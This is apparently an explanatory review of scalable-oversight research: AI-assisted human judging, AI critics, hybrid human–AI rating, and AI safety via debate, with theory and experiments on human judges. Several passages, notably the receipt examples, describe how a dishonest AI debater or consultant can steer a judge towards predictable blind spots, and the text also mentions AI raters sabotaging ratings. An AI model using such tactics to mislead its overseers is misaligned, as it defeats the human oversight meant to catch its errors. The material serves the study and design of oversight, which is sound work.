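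The two groups in the first experiment together scored 71%, significantly less than the model alone. Each of the 192 participants saw one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. But to average 71%, participants must have missed about 103 of the 576 questions on which the model was right. They were therefore about twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. To score higher than a model with 75% accuracy, they would have needed to be more than three times as likely.

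Overseers contributed little even to some of the 72 successes. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat, although it had been wrong when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently wrong.

The experiment also measured overseers' general reasoning ability, which few studies have done. Their accuracy correlated weakly with scores on a numeracy test (0.25) and even more weakly with scores on a logical deduction test (0.15), so neither test would be much use for screening overseers.

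In the second experiment, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A bookkeeper who had read answer A might look up simvastatin, find that doctors often recommend taking it at bedtime, and trust the whole answer more because one detail was true. The effect persisted in the second wave of participants, who received a $15 bonus for each right answer. But only ten people did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, too few to determine how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing it.

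Two of those ten people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered anyone's score, but the spread in their scores suggests that finding good researchers could matter more than choosing between these forms of help.

*Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version published at the AAAI conference, applies its null results only to the simple methods and settings it tested, and states that they are little evidence about the promise of assisted oversight more broadly. Both experiments used two-option questions, and some participants may not have tried very hard. The help was also poor in places. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested research questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

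Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Critics that point out flaws

In the study by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people read a summary of some aspect of a text and listed the summary's flaws. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it took place in a video game. Some people also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

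With this help, people found about 50% more flaws. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help. To check that assisted people weren't just accepting spurious complaints, the researchers had some writers plant a subtle flaw in a summary and record what it was. Unassisted people found the planted flaw 27% of the time. Assisted people found it more often, but still only 45% of the time. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid with help and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

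Listing flaws also differs somewhat from what annotators do in RLHF, which is to compare answers. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with. They also found signs that models could recognise some bad answers without being able to describe what was wrong with them, which limits how much their critiques can reveal.

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), the company's contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' critiques, and it caught many more of the deliberately inserted bugs. The contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task and were experienced in Python, but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required. However, CriticGPT did not pass the deference test. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that it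 beat individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

Newer AI critics find problems that specialists overlook. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The points that only AI reviewers raised were correct 81.8% of the time, so an overseer who accepted them all would be wrong about nearly one in five. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers, so adding another AI critic brings fewer new points than adding another person.

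A shared critique can also make people's judgements less independent. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. If a critique like this is wrong, a majority vote among its readers won't correct the error.

To check a critique, overseers need to recognise the actual mistake, which is harder than sensing that something is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FindTheFlaws*, using long worked answers in which experts had marked the errors. The table shows how often the best model and human experts correctly identified the error in a flawed answer.

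| Material | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% (majority of three clinicians) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| The same, with a correct verdict but faulty reasons | 40% | 26% |

The medical questions were chosen to be hard. A description counted as correct only if it matched another expert's, so the 34% partly measures disagreement between clinicians. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones should do better still. The last row is the most worrying for oversight, because people and models both tended to miss bad reasoning when the conclusion was right. An overseer who checks only conclusions would reward such reasoning, which could fail on the next question.

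### Asking people what they want

Overseers who can't check the finished work might still be able to guide it. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write website specifications on behalf of users with no technical background. Their system breaks the job into small topics and asks the user to choose or rank options on each. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The researchers scored each final document by the share of the user's requirements it met.

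| Model | No conversation | Free chat | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the structured questions improved scores by up to 54%, which is Gemini's gain over free chat. But free chat was a weak baseline, because it did worse than no conversation for two of the three models. Compared with no conversation, the structured questions improved scores by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. Even this comparison is rough, because the versions without conversation ran in different software.

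A language model played nearly all the non-expert users. It had the full list of requirements, so it never had to work them out. The researchers also hired one real person for ten cases, and the score again rose as that person answered more questions. The approach is promising because it asks people about their own wishes, on which they are the authority, but a test with one person can't show how well it works for people in general.

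### Giving people the cases they judge best

People and AI are complementary if they achieve more together than either does alone. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two ways to do this. Rater assistance gives people an AI helper. Hybridization has people and AI judge separately, then uses whichever judgement is likely to be more reliable on each item.

Jain and colleagues tested both on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers screened people from Prolific for general competence, but not for fact-checking skill, and had them decide whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common judgment, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

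| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the cases where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The people were clearly less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Handing those sentences, about 15% of the total, to the people raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. This worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were not quite as hard for people.

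The researchers also tried nine kinds of help on the difficult sentences. The only one that clearly raised accuracy showed people the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it.

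Practice changed the result. In a later round, the accuracy of people without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% figure, because the people who produced it worked later than those who produced the 89.3% figure, and some had taken part before. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps, and might do better to remove it as overseers gain experience.

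This arrangement works only if people are better than the AI on some set of cases that the developer can identify in advance, though they don't have to be better in general. They also need to make different mistakes from the AI and use its evidence without adopting its conclusions. If the AI improves until no such set of cases remains, routing cases to people will only add errors.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even then. Models can be unexpectedly weak at particular problems, and a system that learns to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses may not fool a person. AI raters might one day sabotage the ratings. And people are the source of information about human values, so an AI system can't determine what they want without consulting them.

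A commenter on the post by Bridgers and colleagues disputed the last point, arguing that people answer inconsistently depending on how a question is framed, and that if an AI could accurately predict a human committee's decisions, the committee would not need to meet. The team replied that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and that values change. They also conceded that snap judgements are a poor guide to what people value, and suggested having carefully selected and trained people deliberate over a series of questions instead. An AI would turn their answers into draft principles for them to criticise, and could challenge criticisms that seemed inconsistent. This would need far fewer people than rating answers one by one, but each would have to explain and defend their values under questioning from a system that may be more persuasive than they are.

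## What debate requires of its judge

A bookkeeper who accepts a critic model's bad objection may have nobody to point out the mistake, but in a debate the opponent can. Two AI systems argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge reads the exchange and decides which side gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training both systems by having them play this game against each other. One side's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

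In a debate about simvastatin, one system would defend answer A's advice to space the doses. The other would reply that the antibiotic is still blocking the enzyme at bedtime. If the first system denied this, they would be disagreeing about how long the block lasts, and the second could quote a drug reference. The bookkeeper might never have thought to ask about the enzyme, but can read the quotation. OpenAI compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing in front of a jury.

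A debate follows only one of many possible lines of argument. Irving and Askell think one line can be enough because a skilled debater picks the line most likely to win, and if that one fails, the others probably would have too. The judge also needs something to check. Irving and Askell point out that nobody could usefully debate the result of a coin flip that only the debaters saw.

### Twenty steps to a single receipt

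Suppose a company has a million receipts, none for more than $100, and two AI debaters disagree about the total. Alice says it is $48,300,000, which is correct, and Bob says it is $48,300,005. At five seconds per receipt, a bookkeeper would need about eight months of full-time work to add them up.

Instead, each debater states one subtotal for the first 500,000 receipts and another for the rest. Each debater's subtotals must add up to the total they claimed, so if the totals differ, the subtotals for at least one half must differ too. The debaters move to that half and divide it again. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, 20 halvings are enough to reach a single receipt. Alice says it is for $4, Bob says it is for $9, and the bookkeeper checks it.

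The bookkeeper has checked about 40 additions and read one receipt. Irving and Askell saw the same narrowing in informal games about a photo that the judge couldn't see. Honest players usually won by getting the liar to commit to claims about smaller and smaller regions of the photo.

### A liar who knows the judge's mistakes

Suppose the bookkeeper misreads 1% of the receipts, or 10,000 of them, in a predictable way, because a hurried 4 looks like a 9. The bookkeeper would judge 99% of debates correctly if each debate ended on a random receipt, but Bob chooses where to put the false figure. Bob can agree with Alice about every receipt except one of the 10,000, and the halving then leads to that receipt, because only the subtotals that include it differ. The bookkeeper reads its 4 as a 9, and Bob wins. Bob could win every debate this way even if the bookkeeper misread only one receipt.

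If each misreading adds $5, Bob can also overstate the total by up to $50,000 by including all 10,000 of them. Whichever half Alice disputes, the debate ends at a receipt that the bookkeeper misreads. To go beyond $50,000, Bob would have to misstate some receipt by more than the misreading explains, and Alice could steer the debate to that receipt. With two skilled debaters, the winning total is therefore the one the bookkeeper would have reached, with the same mistakes, after eight months of reading.

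If the bookkeeper instead misread 1% of receipts at random, Bob couldn't plan around it and would lose 99 debates in 100.

A judge's predictable errors can do more damage in debate than in direct labelling. An annotator who is wrong about 5% of questions mainly spoils the answers to those questions, but a dishonest debater can search a long argument for a fact the judge will get wrong. If an answer rests on 100 small facts, and the judge is predictably wrong about a random 1% of such facts, then 63% of answers contain at least one fact that a dishonest debater could use.

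Voudouris (2026) sketched an analysis with the same conclusion, that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute. Voudouris published *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* with Witte and Akata that June. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges do respond to such tactics. Rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

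### The threshold conjecture

In a real argument, unlike in the receipt game, Alice could defend herself by telling the bookkeeper that this clerk's 4s look like 9s and pointing to another receipt for comparison. Accepting the correction would make the bookkeeper more accurate than working alone. But a bookkeeper who trusted first impressions, despite misreading only 1% of receipts, would reach the wrong verdict in every debate where Bob exploited one of those misreadings.

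Irving and Askell generalise this into a conjecture that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens those of judges below it. A good judge, in their account, might be biased but adjust once someone reveals the bias, or might not know where to look for facts but be able to check them. A bad judge accepts misleading evidence and won't listen to explanations of why it is wrong, so a debater's best strategy is to exploit this. Judges can't accept every correction, because a debater can offer false ones. They need skill at judging, and a doctor may have no more of this than a bookkeeper.

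They call the threshold only an intuition and give two ways it could be wrong. There could be a very large middle range in which debate neither clearly works nor clearly fails. The threshold could also differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. They also don't know whether people in general are above or below it.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei argued from their theoretical results that beyond some level of judge performance, the judge no longer limits what debate can achieve in practice. They suggested majority votes and training as ways to improve judges. They also noted that debate can fail even when neither debater lies, because an argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and neither stops to defend, but that the judge doesn't accept. More recently, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported in *When does debate help a weak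 judge?* that debate helped AI judges above a threshold of capability.

### What debate could settle with a perfect judge

Theorists have studied how hard a question debate could settle if the judge were reliable. They usually treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a simple question and returns yes or no.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) compares debate with direct judging, using a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of checking. When a single system supplies the answer, this judge can settle questions in the class NP, where every true "yes" has a short proof. According to the paper, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE if two debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe it is much larger than NP.

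Chess shows where debate's extra power comes from. To prove that White can force a win within 50 moves, a single system would have to cover every reply Black might make, and there are far too many to write down. If one debater plays White and the other plays Black, the judge only has to see who wins one game. But this works only if both debaters play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the original result assumes the honest side can run exponentially many computing steps.

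*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect, across the question and the debate, to reach the right verdict whatever the dishonest side does.

Cross-examination gives an upper limit on how many bits the judge must read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names a step that is wrong. Each step combines two bits into one. If there are s steps, Bob's choice takes log₂ s bits to write down. The judge reads those bits and three more: the step's two inputs and its result. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

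The lower limit has a short proof. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, fewer than 2ᵏ bits could ever affect the verdict. If the right answer depends on all n bits of the question, all n must be among them, so k must be at least log₂ n, which is about 20 for a million bits.

The main theorem is that the judge's reading needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length for exactly the class of questions that debate can settle efficiently:

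PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here f is the question to settle, DQC is its debate query complexity, and "/poly" means that the judge may use extra information that is fixed for each question length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 readings, however complex it is. But 20 is the minimum when every bit matters. By their formula, a computation with a trillion steps could take 43, which is still very few.

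The theorem greatly reduces the amount of judging, but it relies on a judge who never misreads anything. A judge who misread 1% of bits at random would make at least one mistake in about 21% of debates with 23 readings. Repeating the debate would correct for random mistakes, but not for predictable ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many readings a debate would need if people also had to be consulted about their values.

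### Flaws that neither debater can find

Alice could answer Bob about the receipts because she knew every subtotal. In harder arguments, the honest side may know that a claim is false without being able to find the mistake. *Writeup* describes work by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI in late 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators didn't know. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a difficulty that a better judge can't remove. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find.

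Suppose Alice falsely claims that none of the million receipts is forged, and supports this with 1,000 subclaims, each stating that one box of 1,000 receipts is clean. Bob knows from the bank's records that at least one receipt is forged, but there is only time for a laboratory to test one box. If only one box contains a forgery, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it, so Alice wins 99.9% of the time. A forensic accountant would do no better as judge than the bookkeeper, because neither would see the forged receipt unless Bob picked the right box. Ruling against every long argument wouldn't help, since honest arguments can be long too.

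*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) responds with a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. If Bob gives each of the 1,000 boxes a 99.9% chance of being clean, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice has therefore not established the claim, even though Bob can't say which box is bad.

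The protocol requires stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. The argument about the boxes is unstable because lowering each probability from 100% to 99.9% turns a certain conclusion into an unlikely one. The protocol doesn't answer questions that depend on unstable arguments, so it is safe but not useful for them. Irving adds other requirements, including that the prover must know how to answer the claims correctly.

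*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of questions with a simpler protocol. Alice again divides the claim into subclaims. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, which wins the debate, or picks a subclaim to examine. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 papers do. If Alice says that 66 do, at least 17 of those subclaims are false, and Bob has at least a 26% chance of finding one by picking at random. If Alice says that 50 do, only one subclaim may be false, which would reduce Bob's chance to 2%, but he can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes.

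Li and colleagues measure this fragility by its fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If an argument has d layers of subclaims, each with a sensitivity of at most ρ, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ at 4 and three layers, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates, each ending with one human judgement, would catch a false claim 95% of the time. Checking everything would take 99³, or 970,299, human judgements. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it treats human judgement as a black box.

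| Result | Debaters' computing power | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE result (2018) | Unlimited | Always correct |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Unlimited | An exact check of a few bits |
| Prover–estimator debate (2025) | Limited | Correct at the last step, in a stable argument |
| Sensitivity-limited debate (2026) | Limited | Correct at the last step, in an argument that a few errors can't overturn |

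The last two results may tolerate some mistakes by the judge in practice, although their guarantees don't cover such mistakes. In the receipts example, one predictable misreading was enough for the liar to succeed. Alice, in the papers example, has to make at least 17 false subclaims to pass. If the judge were predictably fooled by five of them, Bob's chance of exposing her in one debate would fall from 26% to 18%, but repeated debates would still expose the lie.

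### The assumption of good human input

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), builds on prover–estimator debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and it leaves out questions that involve value judgements. One of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges will face.

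In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides who wins the debate. The assumption is therefore that people's systematic error and any systematic error the model adds each stay within some limit. Random errors should average out during training.

UK AISI can't compare debate's answers directly with the truth, because people often can't determine the truth for themselves. Instead, it compares them with the answers judges would reach if they considered every branch of every argument, which would take far too much work in practice. Debate should reach nearly the same answers with much less work, just as it reached the bookkeeper's own total. If judges would be wrong even after considering every branch, debate will be wrong too.

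Even a careful judge could miss an argument that uses a word in two senses. "Safe" might mean "rarely fatal" in one subclaim and "free of side effects" in another, and a judge who sees only one of those subclaims would notice nothing wrong. Cross-examination guards against this by penalizing inconsistency, but prover–estimator debate does not. There may also be truths that people learn only from long experience and can't defend step by step, such as a doctor's sense that a patient is seriously ill.

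UK AISI suggests testing judges in trial debates, including some in fields such as mathematics where researchers can check the verdicts. But people who judge mathematics well may do worse in other fields, and tests for known biases can't find unknown ones. It is also unclear how low systematic error would have to be. UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It suggests giving judges better tools, choosing the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong.

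*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate it describes, Alice tries to convince the judge of a statement, while Bob tries to refute it and may tamper with some of the human answers. If Alice's claim survives the worst that Bob can do, it should also survive people's actual mistakes, provided there are no more of them than the number of answers Bob was allowed to change.

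With ε at 1%, Bob could alter any 10,000 of the receipts. No receipt is for more than $100, so this would change the total by at most $1 million. Alice could then defend the claim that the total is at least $47.3 million, but not that it is exactly $48.3 million. With a more careful bookkeeper and an ε of 0.1%, Alice could defend a minimum of $48.2 million. Debate could therefore settle rough claims even with a less skilled judge, and would settle more precise ones as the judge's skill improved.

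ε is hard to know, and the commenter Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone would set it. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but ε describes errors on a particular range of questions. Debaters have an incentive to look for unusual questions, which people may get wrong far more often than those in the experiment.

### Juries

Voudouris proposes having a jury of people judge each debate, with the same caveat about shared biases as for any majority vote.

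The size of the jury also matters in the receipts example. Suppose each of five jurors predictably misreads 1% of the million receipts, independently of the others. A majority would then misread about ten receipts, compared with 10,000 for one bookkeeper, but ten is still enough for a liar who can find them. With nine jurors, the expected number falls to about 0.01, so there would probably be none.

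If nine jurors check a million receipts and all misread the same 10,000, a majority vote corrects none of those errors. If each juror instead misreads 5% of the receipts independently, the majority gets only about 33 wrong. A developer would therefore do better with the second jury, even though its members are individually less accurate. AI judges can also share errors, and in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) a panel with highly correlated errors did worse than its best member.

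## Debate experiments with human judges

Only experiments can show how often people side with a dishonest debater. Most of these experiments are a form of sandwiching, in which the researchers know the correct answers and the judge lacks something the debaters have, often a text. For example, the debaters read a long story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote.

Researchers have compared debate with two baselines. In one, people answer without seeing any arguments, so the comparison shows whether debate helps at all. In the other, called consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether having an opponent helps. Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which an overseer hears only from a persuasive system that may be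 wrong.

### Short exchanges about stories

Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 194 Mechanical Turk workers choose between two answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. These judges could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. For each answer, a hired writer had picked out short supporting passages and written a brief argument. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was correct.

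The workers did best when they saw the passages without the arguments, and worst when they had only the story. Those who said in a survey afterwards that they had read the passages were more accurate than those who didn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers mistrusted the arguments, but their mistrust had no clear relation to their accuracy.

The failure may have happened because neither writer had replied to the other, so the same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 32 freelancers, kept the 16 who did best in a trial, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could also decline to answer. Under the first scoring rule, answering was worthwhile only if a judge was at least 60% sure, and the second rule raised that threshold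 to 75%.

| What judges saw besides the story | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, first scoring rule | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Passages, arguments and replies, first rule | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Passages, second scoring rule | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Passages, arguments and replies, second rule | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either rule. The scoring rule had a larger effect on the number of wrong answers, because it gave unsure judges a better reason not to answer.

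Judges in both experiments could skim the story for the answer, so they had less need of the debate, and a debate that ends after one reply puts little pressure on a liar. The second experiment also can't show whether arguments would have helped or harmed the weaker half of the freelancers, because they didn't take part in the main task.

### Practised arguers as judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave the judge no access to the story itself. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask questions. The judge decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn, so both formats offered the same amount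 of text.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person, as consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4, as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Judges could hardly ever guess the answer beforehand, so the baseline is 50% accuracy. The best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or wrong. With human arguers, judges were significantly more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, there was no significant difference, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They saw through 87% of its dishonest consultancies, compared with 60% of those by humans.

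Michael and colleagues reviewed the about 24 debates that judges got wrong and noted one or more causes for each. In 25% of them, the judge had stopped after a single round, and in another 8%, immediately after switching sides. In these roughly eight debates, the debaters had no chance to respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. If an extra round had corrected them all, accuracy would have risen to almost 90%. A rule that makes judges wait before deciding could therefore make up for some impatience.

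Other mistakes are harder to prevent with a rule. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest side had played on a false intuition. The honest debater was partly to blame in 46% of these debates, having failed to use important evidence.

The judges had more relevant experience than ordinary crowdworkers. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on New York University's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. Participants served as both debaters and judges, so they knew from experience how a liar might argue. They learned the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. In these meetings, judges were advised to tell a consultant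 how the other answer might be true, because this made the consultant look harder for evidence against it.

The 84% figure therefore estimates what practised arguers can do with steady feedback. It is weak evidence of how the bookkeeper would judge a first debate.

Even in this group, some people judged better than others. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their combined debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of that must be luck, because these judges were singled out after their results were known. A statistical model that the researchers fitted as a check suggests a smaller spread. It estimates that a judge one standard deviation above the average would be right in about 90% of the human debates, and a judge one standard deviation below in about 79%. The same calculation gives 97% and 52% for GPT-4 consultancies. This hints that skill matters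 more when the judge has no opposing debater to rely on, but 76 sessions are too few to be sure.

### Trained judges and AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) kept the hidden story but replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. For each turn, the model wrote 16 drafts, and an AI grader chose the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates lasted three rounds and could not exceed 900 words. As before, judges could see which quotations were genuine.

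The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds people by referral. After a training phase, they kept the 21 who best agreed with one another and best explained their verdicts. This selection needed no answer key, so it is the kind of filter Irving and Askell hoped to find, though it may favour people who share the majority's mistakes. The 21 judges practised on seven batches of questions over five weeks before the final test.

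| What the judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and the two answers | 60% |
| A consultancy | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

In a second version, judges could comment and ask questions after each round, but their accuracy with debate stayed the same. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who asks questions can steer a debate towards whatever remains unclear. The result suggests that judges do not need to think up good questions, at least when two capable debaters are already looking for each other's mistakes.

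The judges also had a good sense of when they might be wrong. If a developer had used only the verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, it would have kept 65% of all debate verdicts, and 94% of those were right, compared with about 77% of the discarded ones. The judges tended to be underconfident, which is safer in an overseer than overconfidence.

When judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had argued weakly and quoted the wrong passages. Errors in consultancies usually happened because the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the crucial passages.

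These are the best results that human judges have achieved with debate, but the judges lacked only access to the story. They could immediately understand any passage they were shown, whereas the bookkeeper might not understand a passage from a pharmacology textbook. The verified quotations also made the judges' task easier. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

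### Judges with beliefs of their own

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied how judges' prior opinions affect their judging. Judges have no prior opinions about an obscure science fiction story, so the study used 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as claims about how well homemade cloth masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. The researchers screened 650 people from Prolific and chose 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with sceptical ones. The AI debaters and consultants, all copies of GPT-4o, could look up and cite scientific evidence that the judges did not have. Each judge said whether a claim was true before and after three rounds of argument.

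| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The mainstream and sceptical groups started with almost the same accuracy, so holding mainstream views gave people little advantage on specific claims. Debate then raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. It beat consultancy by 15.2 points in the mainstream group but by only 4.7 points in the sceptical group, and that smaller lead could be due to chance.

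The difference came from how each group treated a lone consultant. When the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, mainstream judges kept the right answer in 39.5% of sessions and sceptical judges in 60.9%. When the judge was wrong and the consultant was right, mainstream judges changed their minds in 77.5% of sessions and sceptical judges in 72.1%. The sceptics were better at resisting bad advice without being much worse at accepting good advice, though each figure rests on only 40 to 76 sessions. One possible explanation is that an opposing debater gives trusting judges some of the suspicion that sceptical judges already have.

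Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always answering 50%. They scored 0.335 after consultancy, which means their confidence was misleading.

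Carro and colleagues (October 2026) chose subjects on which people were likely to have weak beliefs. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific for five experiments and kept the responses of 507, each of whom judged only once. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and pictures of black holes. A judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Unlike in the story experiments, the debaters had no private text, so the judges were at a disadvantage because they knew less about the subject than the model did.

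| What people did | People | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% → 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

In the first row, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). With consultancy, 16 people moved towards the truth and 18 moved away from it, yet confidence rose the most. The third row shows a test of whether people could apply what they learned to another question about the same development. Their accuracy afterwards was not significantly better than chance.

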